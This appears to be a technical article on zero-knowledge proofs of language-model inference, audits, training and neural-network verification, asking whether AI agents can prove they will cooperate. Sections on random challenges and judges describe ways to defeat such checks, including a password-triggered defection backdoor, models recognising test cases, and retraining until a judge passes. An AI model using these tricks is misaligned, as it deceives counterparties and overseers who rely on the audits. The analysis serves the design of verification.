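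Solberg corrects for size by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. Per billion parameters, zkLLM needs 30 milliseconds per token, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Sable is therefore 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores. Dividing by 3.5 leaves a factor of 11 to 18, some of which must come from the GPU's higher clock speed and from Sable's omission of zero knowledge. FlashProve's figure is better evidence of progress because it includes zero knowledge.

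### Where the cost comes from

A network running normally can discard most intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but the prover has to account for all of them. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 83 billion intermediate values and makes 108 billion table lookups, or roughly 20 million values and 26 million lookups per token. At 16,384 tokens there are about 600 billion values, which at four bytes each would fill 2.4 terabytes, 25 times the memory of the GPU. Sable therefore works through the network one layer at a time and recomputes values when it needs them again.

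The arithmetic is also slower. AI chips are fast because they have specialised circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas a proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime. In zkLLM that prime is about 256 bits long, so on hardware that handles 32 bits at a time, each number has to be split into eight pieces. The simplest way to multiply two of these numbers takes 64 smaller multiplications before the reduction modulo the prime, compared with one for Sable's 31-bit prime. Xia and colleagues note that GPU provers run almost entirely on the chip's general integer circuits, and that until very recently none used the specialised ones.

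The prover also has to make commitments, which means encoding and hashing every committed value or using it in an equally laborious calculation on elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove a claim about them. Unlike intermediate values, the weights need only one commitment, which the owner can reuse in many proofs. Each proof still has to open that commitment, but the work of opening it hardly depends on the length of the text. Several texts can share one opening, which is one reason why Sable proves four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds instead of 370, or 4.4 cents per sequence.

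A single text of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds to prove, much longer than those four shorter texts, even though the total number of tokens is the same. In the attention layers, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, and the prover needs a committed value and a lookup for each comparison. A text four times as long has sixteen times as many comparisons. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half the prover's work.

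Memory limits how much text a proof can cover. In Solberg's tests, a single text of 32,768 tokens exceeded the GPU's 96 gigabytes, as did a batch of eight 4,096-token texts. FlashProve's published measurements stop at 1,024 tokens, and the system needs about 260 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to GPU memory. None of the systems in the table can handle an agent that has to read a long contract before deciding whether to cooperate.

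Some of the proving time is due to unfinished engineering. Before building Sable, Solberg estimated from hardware speeds that a 4,096-token proof should take 38 seconds. The real prover takes about two and a half times as long, partly because it runs thousands of small steps per layer, and each step takes a minimum time no matter how little work it involves.

Faster proving has come with larger proofs. zkLLM's elliptic-curve proof is under 200 kilobytes. FlashProve and Sable use hashes instead, and their proofs are about 18.8 megabytes and 135 mebibytes, respectively. More than half of a Sable proof consists of values that the verifier spot-checks. The verifier looks at 153 places in each of about 32,600 columns of data and receives four numbers for each place. Checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and Merbaum and colleagues report about 21 seconds for FlashProve.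 Solberg plans to address these problems with a second, much shorter proof that the verifier would have accepted the first one. He estimates that its first layer would add about 10% to the proving work, but he has built only parts of it.

### The quantised model is a different model

Solberg tested how closely the quantised version of Qwen2.5-32B follows the original by comparing their most likely tokens at every position in WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. They agreed 86.3% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, agreement was 82.4%. Two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B that aren't designed for proofs agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions, so most of the disagreement comes from choices that make the proof feasible. FlashProve's model did better, agreeing with its 16-bit counterpart at 93.2% of positions on one set of texts and 90.6% on another.

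The loss is smaller on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The quantised Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% against 88.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But models with similar scores can still behave differently. On GSM8K, the quantised Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers by writing out its reasoning step by step, whereas the original did so in 92.

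Small disagreements also add up over a reply. If each token had an independent 13.7% chance of differing, the two models would write the same ten-token reply only 23% of the time. They probably disagree less often when choosing between "cooperate" and "defect", which may be a much more clear-cut choice than the next word of an encyclopedia article. Even so, a proof that the quantised model cooperates is only moderately good evidence that the original does too.

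An agent that acts with the quantised model avoids the mismatch and loses little speed, but it performs slightly worse. In Solberg's tests, his software generated 27.5 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 25.3 for the standard 8-bit version, but with 32 users at once it ran at 79% of that version's speed. Extra precision in the attention layers would recover about a third of the lost accuracy, measured by how well the model predicts text, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

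### One token or the whole reply

A FlashProve proof normally shows that one token is the model's most likely continuation of a given text. This may be all the other side needs if the model only has to choose between two actions. The proof is much weaker if the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning is then part of the given text, and the proof doesn't show that the model wrote it. The model's owner could write an argument for cooperating, add it to the prompt, and prove that the model's next word is "cooperate".

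FlashProve has an option that checks every token of a stored reply, but the check is looser than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. It doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Sable has none of these gaps, and in Solberg's test its sampling check added no measurable time.

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, removes the need for a quantised model. The agent runs its normal floating-point model, and the prover afterwards proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding errors. Proofs still take a lot of compute, with one for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, taking 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has yet to show that this version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge.

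Song designed the sampling to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model, and it suits that purpose better than cooperation. With the default settings, a prover can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Changing "cooperate" to "defect" in a 100-token reply alters 1% of it, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work and would still let this change through.

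### How many proofs the weights can survive

FlashProve allows 688,127 batches per commitment, or about 16 million requests if every batch is full. A request proved alone would presumably use up a whole batch. At 223 seconds per batch, one GPU would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a company with a thousand GPUs would reach it in under two days. The company could then make a new commitment in about 39 minutes, but this would have a different fingerprint, so the company would have to repeat anything it had proved about the old commitment or prove that both contain the same weights.

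For Sable, the roughly 19,000 proofs that would expose all the weights take one GPU about twenty days and cost about $1,200, far less than a 32-billion-parameter model is worth. Solberg's formula implies that ten proofs reveal only about 0.04% of the encoded weights to the verifier. That might be tolerable with a single counterpart, but an agent that deals with thousands has to assume that they can pool what they have seen.

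### The price of a ten-message negotiation

Suppose two agents exchange ten messages and attach a Sable proof to each. If the conversation and instructions stay within 4,096 tokens, the proofs cost at most about 64 cents, while running the models without proofs would cost just over one cent. Making the proofs one after another takes 15 minutes and 25 seconds, and checking them takes another three minutes. The agents also send each other about 1.3 gibibytes of data. They could save time by talking first and proving afterwards, as long as the proofs arrive before either side has to act. Ten GPUs in parallel would make the proofs in about a minute and a half for the same price.

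In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation is worth 4 more units of payoff to the pair than mutual defection. If the proofs made the agents cooperate, they would be worth paying 64 cents for whenever one unit was worth more than 16 cents. That cost is negligible for a contract worth thousands of dollars, but far too high for two agents negotiating over a data request worth a tenth of a cent.

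Hiding the weights raises the price. Ten messages of 80 tokens each would fit into FlashProve's 1,024-token window, with room for instructions. Proving all 800 tokens separately, in full batches, would take about two hours of GPU time. If an H100 also rented for $2.50 an hour, which may be too low, this would cost about $5. Proving only a final one-word decision would take 58.8 seconds and cost about 4 cents. Nobody has built a version of Sable that hides the weights, but it might cost little more than the present one if the 3% overhead that Succinct reports for its masking tool also applied to Sable.

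Proofs for larger models would cost more, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters each token uses. At Sable's rate, proving a 4,096-token message from a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token would take about 14 minutes and cost about 59 cents, provided that the prover had enough memory. Ten such messages would cost about $6, a small sum for most commercial agreements. The delay is a bigger problem than the price for agents that must act quickly. Trading algorithms, for example, often respond in a fraction of a second, so the opportunity would be gone before a proof was ready.

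## Which other facts about a hidden model can be proved?

A proof of inference covers one run of a model. Someone deciding whether to cooperate with the model would also like to know how often it cooperates, what data it learned from and how its developer trained it. Researchers have built proofs of all these things, although mostly for models far smaller than those that could act as agents. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, put many of the claims into a single form, which amounts to this:

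I know weights w and training data D that match the commitments C_w and C_D, and P(w, D, S) = 1.

S is a public list of test cases. P is a program, known to both sides, that outputs 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Some claims can be checked with only the weights and either the test cases or the training data.

### A score on a listed set of games

The simplest such program runs the model on N test cases and counts the right answers. The claim is then

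(number of cases i with f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N ≥ a.

Suppose the two sides list 100 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and wording. Each xᵢ describes one game, and each yᵢ is "cooperate". With a = 0.98, the proof shows that the model cooperates in at least 98 of the 100 games.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate this for neural networks of any standard type. Its system proves each answer separately and then combines the proofs. Proving an answer took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters and 3.1 seconds for one with 19,800. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, one five-hundredth the size of GPT-2, proving a single token took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key. At that speed, proving the results of a test with 100 one-token answers would take 77 hours.

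The newer systems from the previous section would make such a test affordable. Working through four texts at a time, Sable could prove the model's replies in 100 games of 4,096 tokens each. This would take about an hour and three quarters and cost $4.40. FlashProve, which hides the weights, could prove 100 one-word answers to 1,024-token prompts in five batches, which would take about 19 minutes in total.

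If the owner hands over the 100 separate proofs, the other side sees every answer, including the games in which the model defected. The owner may want to hide those games because they show when the model stops cooperating. South and colleagues suggest a further proof that takes the separate proofs as its input and reveals only the final score, but someone has to write and check a new program for each way of scoring. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) hides the score as well. In its system, each participant in a joint training project proves only that the model's error on the participant's own private data is below an agreed threshold. The paper tests the system on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and human activities.

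A would-be cooperator learns nothing from the score about games that aren't on the list. Luck and colleagues found that a model could provably score over 99% on an audit's test cases and still score below 30% on new cases of the same kind, if its owner knew the test cases before committing to the weights. Choosing the cases after the owner commits prevents this. If a public lottery picked the 100 games from a large agreed pool, a score of 98 would be evidence about the whole pool. A model that defects in more than about 6% of the pool's games would score 98 or higher less than 5% of the time. The owner would then have seen those 100 games, so a test of its next model would need new ones.

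### An audit of the weights and the training data

An audit can also examine what the model learned from. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that proves claims of the form

I know w and D that match C_w and C_D, w = Train(D), and F(D, w) = v.

In ZkAudit, the developer first publishes hashes of its training data and its final weights, and proves that honest training on that data produces those weights. Training uses random numbers, for instance to decide the order of the examples. ZkAudit takes them from a public source of time-stamped random bits, so the developer can't choose an order that suits it. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The auditor learns the result and the network's architecture, but nothing else about the data or the weights.

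In a negotiation, F could count the training examples that contain the other side's name. If the count is zero, the developer didn't train the model to treat that name differently, although the developer could have used a description of the other side instead. A count of the examples that reward breaking an agreement would be more informative, but someone would have to write a program that recognises them. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against a developer that manipulates the data itself, because the proof would still be valid if the developer trained the model honestly on the manipulated data.

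*OATH* (2024) proves something about the decisions that a model has made for real clients. It concerns fairness, a common measure of which is the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision:

|(approved in group A) / (size of group A) − (approved in group B) / (size of group B)| ≤ t.

If a bank's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 55 of 100 from the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.05. OATH uses about as little communication to answer clients as an ordinary service does, and leaves the audit for later. The number of past answers the audit checks hardly grows with the total. A fixed sample can be enough because the chance of finding a false answer depends on how common false answers are. If 1% of the recorded answers are false, 459 random checks will find at least one 99% of the time, whether the record contains ten thousand answers or ten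 million.

OATH ran 1,343 times faster than earlier work on neural networks and can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters. *FairZK* (2025) later reported running 96 to 161 times faster than OATH on small models, where OATH took a second or less.

The same kind of proof could give an agent a verifiable track record without identifying the parties it has dealt with. For example, its owner could prove that the agent accepted fair offers from small firms about as often as from large ones. The owner would also have to prove how often the agent accepted fair offers overall, since an agent that defects against everyone treats small and large firms equally. Even a good record is weak evidence of how an agent will act in a deal much larger than any in the record, because it may behave well in small deals and defect once the gain is big enough.

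### How the model was trained

ZkAudit's claim contains the equation w = Train(D), which developers can also prove by itself. *ZKBoost* (2026) does this for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

For neural networks, the procedure is a long series of small steps, in the simplest case

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × g(wₜ, batch t).

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A proof of one step must cover the network's ordinary run, a backward pass that computes the gradient, and the update. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes orders of magnitude more computation, often involves random numbers, and consists of steps that each depend on the ones before.

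*zkDL* (2023) showed how to use a zero-knowledge form of sumcheck to prove training steps while hiding both the data and the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected performance figures for several earlier and later systems. The table adds VeriLoRA, with its speed taken from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

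| System | Model (parameters) | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression (1,000) | Whole training run | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Logistic regression (41,000) | Whole training run | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2 (3.5m) | One training step | 328 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 (10.1m) | One training step | 882 s |
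| VeriLoRA (2026) | OPT-13B (13bn) | One fine-tuning step | About 250 s |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a training run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days for an image classifier with less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters. VeriLoRA is more practical because it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Proving 1,000 such steps would take just under three days on one GPU. A developer could therefore prove that it had briefly fine-tuned a model for cooperation, but the proof wouldn't cover how the original model was trained.

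An agent considering cooperation might learn that the hidden model was trained by a particular public procedure. This helps only if people know how models trained that way tend to behave. Researchers could, for instance, train many models by the same procedure, publish them and test how often they defect. A proof of training would then make those results relevant to the hidden model.

An owner who gives such a proof has to keep at least one of the procedure, the data, the starting weights and the random numbers private. If all four were public, anyone with enough computing power could repeat the training and obtain the secret weights. If the owner hides only the random numbers, the other side can still train and study a similar model, and may learn roughly when the hidden model gives in to threats. Hiding the data makes this much harder, but the data could be what taught the model to defect.

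### Proving how much computation went into training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove the pre-training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times. Their design avoids most of this overhead by checking random samples. The developer commits to the procedure, the data and the starting weights before training begins. During training, it publishes hashes of certain intermediate results at every step, while devices controlled by the auditor record the traffic between the machines, which makes it hard to fabricate a run.

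The auditor later picks a step and some random entries, and the developer proves that these entries are correct. If 1% of the entries in a matrix product are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about one in 10²⁰. The proof would apply to the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, so there would be no separate quantised model.

The same design can prove a limit on the total amount of computation. If Fₜ is the number of arithmetic operations up to step t, each step's proof shows that

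Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ + (operations in step t) and Fₜ ≤ F_max,

where F_max is a limit that the developer fixes at the start. This says little about whether a model will cooperate, since a model trained with little computation can defect as easily as any other. It is much more useful when the agreement is about training. If two countries have each promised not to train a model above a certain size, keeping below the limit is the cooperative act, and the proof gives each exactly the assurance it needs about the other's run.

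Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the chips must perform their additions in the same order every time. This estimate excludes the proofs themselves. Based on the paper's figures, proving a single sampled step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours.

Nobody has built the system, and its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years. They see the backward pass as the greatest risk, because nobody has yet proved one for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The design also omits mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning after pre-training. Omitting reinforcement learning matters more for cooperation because developers use it to shape how a model behaves, so a developer could prove that its pre-training was faultless and then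 train the model to defect.

### Proving the result of training instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving the training steps by proving only how well the finished model performs. Their claim is

v = L(f(w, S)),

where L is a scoring rule and S is a set of texts. The order of events is what makes the score informative:

1. The auditor chooses the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores.
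2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer computes the score and proves that it is correct.

The developer has to fix the weights before it sees the texts, so it can't fit the model to them. The proof shows the model's test score on new questions. It doesn't show how the weights came about, although "PoT" in the system's name stands for "proof of training".

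The usual scoring rule adds up −log p over all the tokens tested, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right token. This suits an agent that samples its actions from those probabilities. Suppose the right token in each of 100 games is "cooperate" and the total is 0.5. The agent will then cooperate in all 100 games with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Counting how often the model's most likely token is right could be far too optimistic, because a model that defects 40% of the time in every game would get a perfect score.

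For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the network's operations on artificial inputs, and the team hasn't published the time for a complete proof of a real model. The 131 seconds works out at about 20 milliseconds per token per billion parameters, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for FlashProve, though FlashProve ran on a newer GPU. A developer could get the same assurance sooner by following the four steps with FlashProve.

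If the other side chooses the texts, it can use them to search for secrets such as the agent's threshold for giving in to threats. Drawing the texts at random from an agreed pool, after the developer has committed to the weights, would prevent this and still stop the developer from preparing for the test. The developer could also prove that the score is in the acceptable range without revealing the score.

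### Claims that depend on someone's judgement

For every claim so far, both sides can write down a program that decides whether it is true. No such program exists for many of the things people want to know about a possible partner, such as whether it is honest. The natural way to find out is to ask someone whose judgement they trust. Computer scientists use the word "oracle" for an outside source that a program can ask for answers it can't work out itself. The oracle could be a person, a laboratory test or the web.

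*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that not every claim that depends on an oracle has a zero-knowledge proof. This holds even if the prover and verifier can both query the oracle and can work for much longer than it takes to check the claim directly.

The argument uses a large table of zeros and ones, each set by a fair coin toss. The table has m columns and 2ᵐ rows, each with its own label. The only way to see an entry is to give the oracle the row's label and the column number. The prover claims that at least one row contains only zeros, and its secret is the label of such a row. With m = 3, there are eight rows, each with a one in eight chance of being all zeros, and about a third of such tables have no all-zero row. With m = 100, there are far too many rows to search, but anyone who knows the right label can check the row with 100 questions to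 the oracle.

Suppose there were a reliable proof of this claim that kept the label secret. The contradiction appears in five steps:

1. Take a table with no all-zero row. The claim is false, so the verifier should reject it.
2. A cheating prover picks a random row r and runs the honest prover's program with r as the secret. Whenever the program asks about row r, the cheat answers "zero" instead of passing on the oracle's real answer.
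3. Now take a table that is the same except that row r really is all zeros. The claim is true, so the verifier should accept it. The honest prover sends exactly the messages that the cheating prover sent in the other case.
4. Since the messages are the same and the tables differ only in row r, the verifier can tell the two cases apart only by asking the oracle about row r.
5. To ask about row r, the verifier has to give its label, which is the secret.

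So either the verifier can be fooled or it learns the secret. Adding an opponent who argues against the prover, as in debate, a proposed method of AI oversight, doesn't help. If the opponent knows the secret, it can pass the secret to the verifier. If it doesn't, the five steps above apply to the opponent and verifier together, just as they did to the single verifier.

Chiesa and colleagues illustrate their result with medical records and drug candidates, but it also suggests a difficulty, which they don't discuss, for proving a claim such as "a human judge finds this model trustworthy". The weights correspond to the row's label, and the judge's opinions to the entries. If the judge reached the verdict by studying the weights, the other side could confirm it only by asking the judge about the same weights, which it would need to have. The theorem doesn't strictly rule out a private proof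 here, because a real judge's opinions of similar models are related, unlike the entries in the table. The difficulty also disappears if the questions to the judge don't depend on the secret weights, since the other side can then ask them itself.

Chiesa and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the judge signs each question together with its answer, the owner can prove this:

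I know weights w and a list of signed answers such that every signature is valid and the agreed check accepts the model when run on w with these answers.

A verifier no longer has to ask the judge anything, so the claim is again about an ordinary computation. The proof can therefore hide the weights, the questions and the answers.

A model could play 100 games chosen after its owner had committed to the weights. A judge would read the model's replies and sign a verdict on each. The owner could then prove that the committed model wrote all 100 replies and that at least 95 have a signed verdict of "trustworthy". The judge would see the replies but not the weights, and the party checking the proof would see neither.

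The other side has to trust the judge to sign only genuine verdicts and to keep the signing key safe. The model's owner has to trust the judge too, because the judge sees every question and any secrets in it. Even with an honest judge, the proof establishes only that the judge gave these verdicts, so it is still valid if the model fooled the judge.

The two sides could avoid relying on a person by using an AI model with public weights as the judge. The owner can then prove the verdict without any signature, but has to prove the judge's runs as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer could prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the training data. However, the owner can run a public judge any number of times before committing to the weights, and can keep training the model until it passes.

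## Can a proof cover situations in which the model has not been tested?

A provable test score covers a list of games that the model has already played. A conditional cooperator would like a stronger claim:

for every input x in X, f(w, x) = "cooperate".

Here X is a set of situations that includes the one in which the two agents will meet. Neither side can usually test that exact situation beforehand, because it depends on what the other agent writes and on terms they have not yet settled. The side checking the model can test it on situations drawn at random from X and estimate how often it would defect. Alternatively, the model's owner can analyse the weights and try to cover all of X at once.

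### Random challenges

Suppose the owner commits to the weights, and a public lottery then draws n situations from an agreed distribution. If the model defects in a share p of all situations, the probability that it cooperates in all n drawn situations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if the owner proves that the model cooperated every time, the other side can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

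With n = 300, the bound is 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. At Sable's speed and price for 4,096 tokens, the 300 proofs would take one GPU 7.7 hours, cost about $19, and leak about 1.2% of the encoded weights to the verifier. The number of proofs needed is inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 proofs. Those would take one GPU 32 days, cost about $1,900, and leak every weight.

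One defection among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. A model that defects in 1% of situations has a 4.9% chance of passing, so if its owner could ask for a new draw after each failure, it would pass within 14 attempts about half the time. The other side therefore has to know how many attempts there were.

The bound holds only for the distribution of situations that the lottery draws from. If some situations are up to ten times as common in real dealings as in the lottery, a 1% bound becomes a 10% bound. If the lottery never draws deals above $1,000, there is no bound for a deal worth $1 million.

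A model might also recognise the tests. Test games often contain invented company names and round numbers, and a model that cooperates when these appear could still defect on a real contract. Adding real contracts to the pool would help, but a dishonest owner could, for example, train the model to defect whenever its instructions contain a certain ten-character password. There are about 3.7 quadrillion passwords of that length made of lowercase letters and digits, so the lottery would almost certainly never draw the right one. The 1% bound would be correct, but the owner could still make the model defect at will.

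### Bounding a network's output over a whole region

A proof can cover every situation if the set of situations is small enough. Suppose the two sides fix the wording of the game and allow only whole-number payoffs from 0 to 10. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma must satisfy T > R > P > S, so there are 330 possible games. Proving the model's answer in all of them would cost about $21 with Sable. Covering every input isn't possible with free text, because 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages.

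Neural-network verifiers are programs that try to settle a claim about a whole region of inputs without running the network on each one. They do this by calculating bounds on the output. Take a tiny network whose only input x is the gain from defecting, which can be anything from 0 to 2. It has two hidden neurons, each of which applies the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

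h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), score = 0.5 + h₁ − h₂.

The model cooperates if the score is positive. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, this method only guarantees that the score is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the claim. The bound is too pessimistic because h₁ is 0 only when x = 0 and h₂ is 1 only when x = 2, so the two cannot happen together.

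CROWN, a method behind many leading verifiers, avoids this by writing its bounds in terms of x. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that CROWN encloses each neuron's function between two straight lines. In this example, h₁ is exactly x, and h₂ never rises above x/2, the line joining its values at the two ends of the range. The score is therefore at least 0.5 + x − x/2, which is never below 0.5. The model cooperates for every x from 0 to 2, including the infinitely many values that nobody has tested.

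Straight-line bounds can be too loose to prove a true claim. If the score were 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂, its lowest value would again be 0.5, at x = 1. But the basic version of CROWN has to use either 0 or x − 1 as the lower line for h₂, and both give a lower bound of −0.5. The verifier can then split the range at x = 1. On each side of that point h₂ is a straight line, so the bounds are exact and prove the claim. But every neuron with a bend inside the region may need a split, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces.

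Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that this difficulty isn't peculiar to one method. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a claim is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" all true at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

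max(0, c − a − b)

is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network also has to rule out values between 0 and 1, and for this it can use max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let the score be the sum of all these terms. The model then defects only on a solution to the puzzle, and it cooperates on every input exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast and exact would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

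### How large a network verifiers can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical verifiers do much better on many networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers. One benchmark has 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks much like the one above, and four tools solved them all. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting.

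| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Claims proved | Claims refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
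| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the aircraft networks. When Katz and colleagues used these networks as their test case in 2017, a single claim could take days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every claim about a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of the claims about transformers with fewer than 80,000. The transformer result is more relevant here because language models are also transformers. The benchmark's designers had already made these networks unusually small, with two or three layers, because transformers are so hard to verify. One other tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of the transformer claims. But the designers had removed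 claims with known counterexamples, so false reports of success would rarely be detected on this benchmark, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

The regions are also tiny. Each claim about a vision transformer covers the images that differ from a given one by at most 1/255 in each colour value, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The claims in the control-system benchmark cover every state the system can be in, which is closer to what a conditional cooperator wants, but its networks have at most 4,000 parameters.

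*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the idea to a language model, GPT-2. It checks whether the next token stays the same when the numbers that represent a text change very slightly. Its bounds rely on a safety factor of 2, chosen because it eliminated every false certificate in 450 trial cases. The bounds are therefore well-tested estimates and don't give a conditional cooperator a mathematical guarantee.

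A developer can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the training aimed at changes of up to 2/255, one classifier was right about 83.5% of the images, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee its answer for 66.0%. When the training aimed at changes four times as large, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. If the same trade-off applied to agents, one that was easy to verify might not be competent enough to be worth dealing with.

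### Proving a certificate without showing the weights

When a verifier succeeds, the bounds it produces serve as a certificate for the claim. Finding these bounds requires the weights, so the model's owner has to run the verifier and then prove in zero knowledge that the certificate is valid. Both steps are obstacles, and a faster proof system helps only with the second.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind. It proves that a model would make the same decision about a loan applicant whether or not the applicant was a foreign worker. The proof also covers anyone whose other details lie within a distance ε of the applicant's. An agent could use such a proof to show that its answer to an offer doesn't depend on who made it.

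ReLU neurons divide the space of inputs into flat-sided cells, and within each cell the network is linear. FairProof starts in the applicant's cell and crosses the nearest wall first, then the next nearest, until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. The distance to that wall gives ε. To reduce computation, the proof uses a lower bound on each distance, which can make the model look less fair than it is but never fairer. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the largest networks in the experiments had two hidden layers with eight and two neurons. For one of the loan datasets, a proof took about 1.17 minutes per applicant and was 43.5 kilobytes in size. The proof also reveals how many walls the search crossed.

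Zhong and colleagues have since built PANDA, which handles networks with up to 2.9 million parameters by proving CROWN's straight-line bounds. The owner first runs CROWN normally, then commits to the weights, the lines and all the intermediate bounds. The proof only has to show that each line lies on the correct side of the neuron's function, so it doesn't have to repeat the search for good lines.

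For a ReLU, the upper line only has to match the function at the two ends of the range. That isn't enough for smooth S-shaped functions, because a line could lie above the curve at every tested point and still dip below it in between. For these functions, PANDA needs to test only four points: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line. Showing whether the last two fell inside the range would leak information about the weights, so the proof uses a condition that works wherever they fall.

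For PANDA's largest ReLU network, which recognises handwritten digits, CROWN finds a certificate in 0.44 seconds. Proving the certificate takes 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking the proof takes about 10 seconds. For two networks of the same size with S-shaped activation functions, proving takes around 330 seconds each. These times exclude the masks that make a proof zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect the masks to add only a small constant factor.

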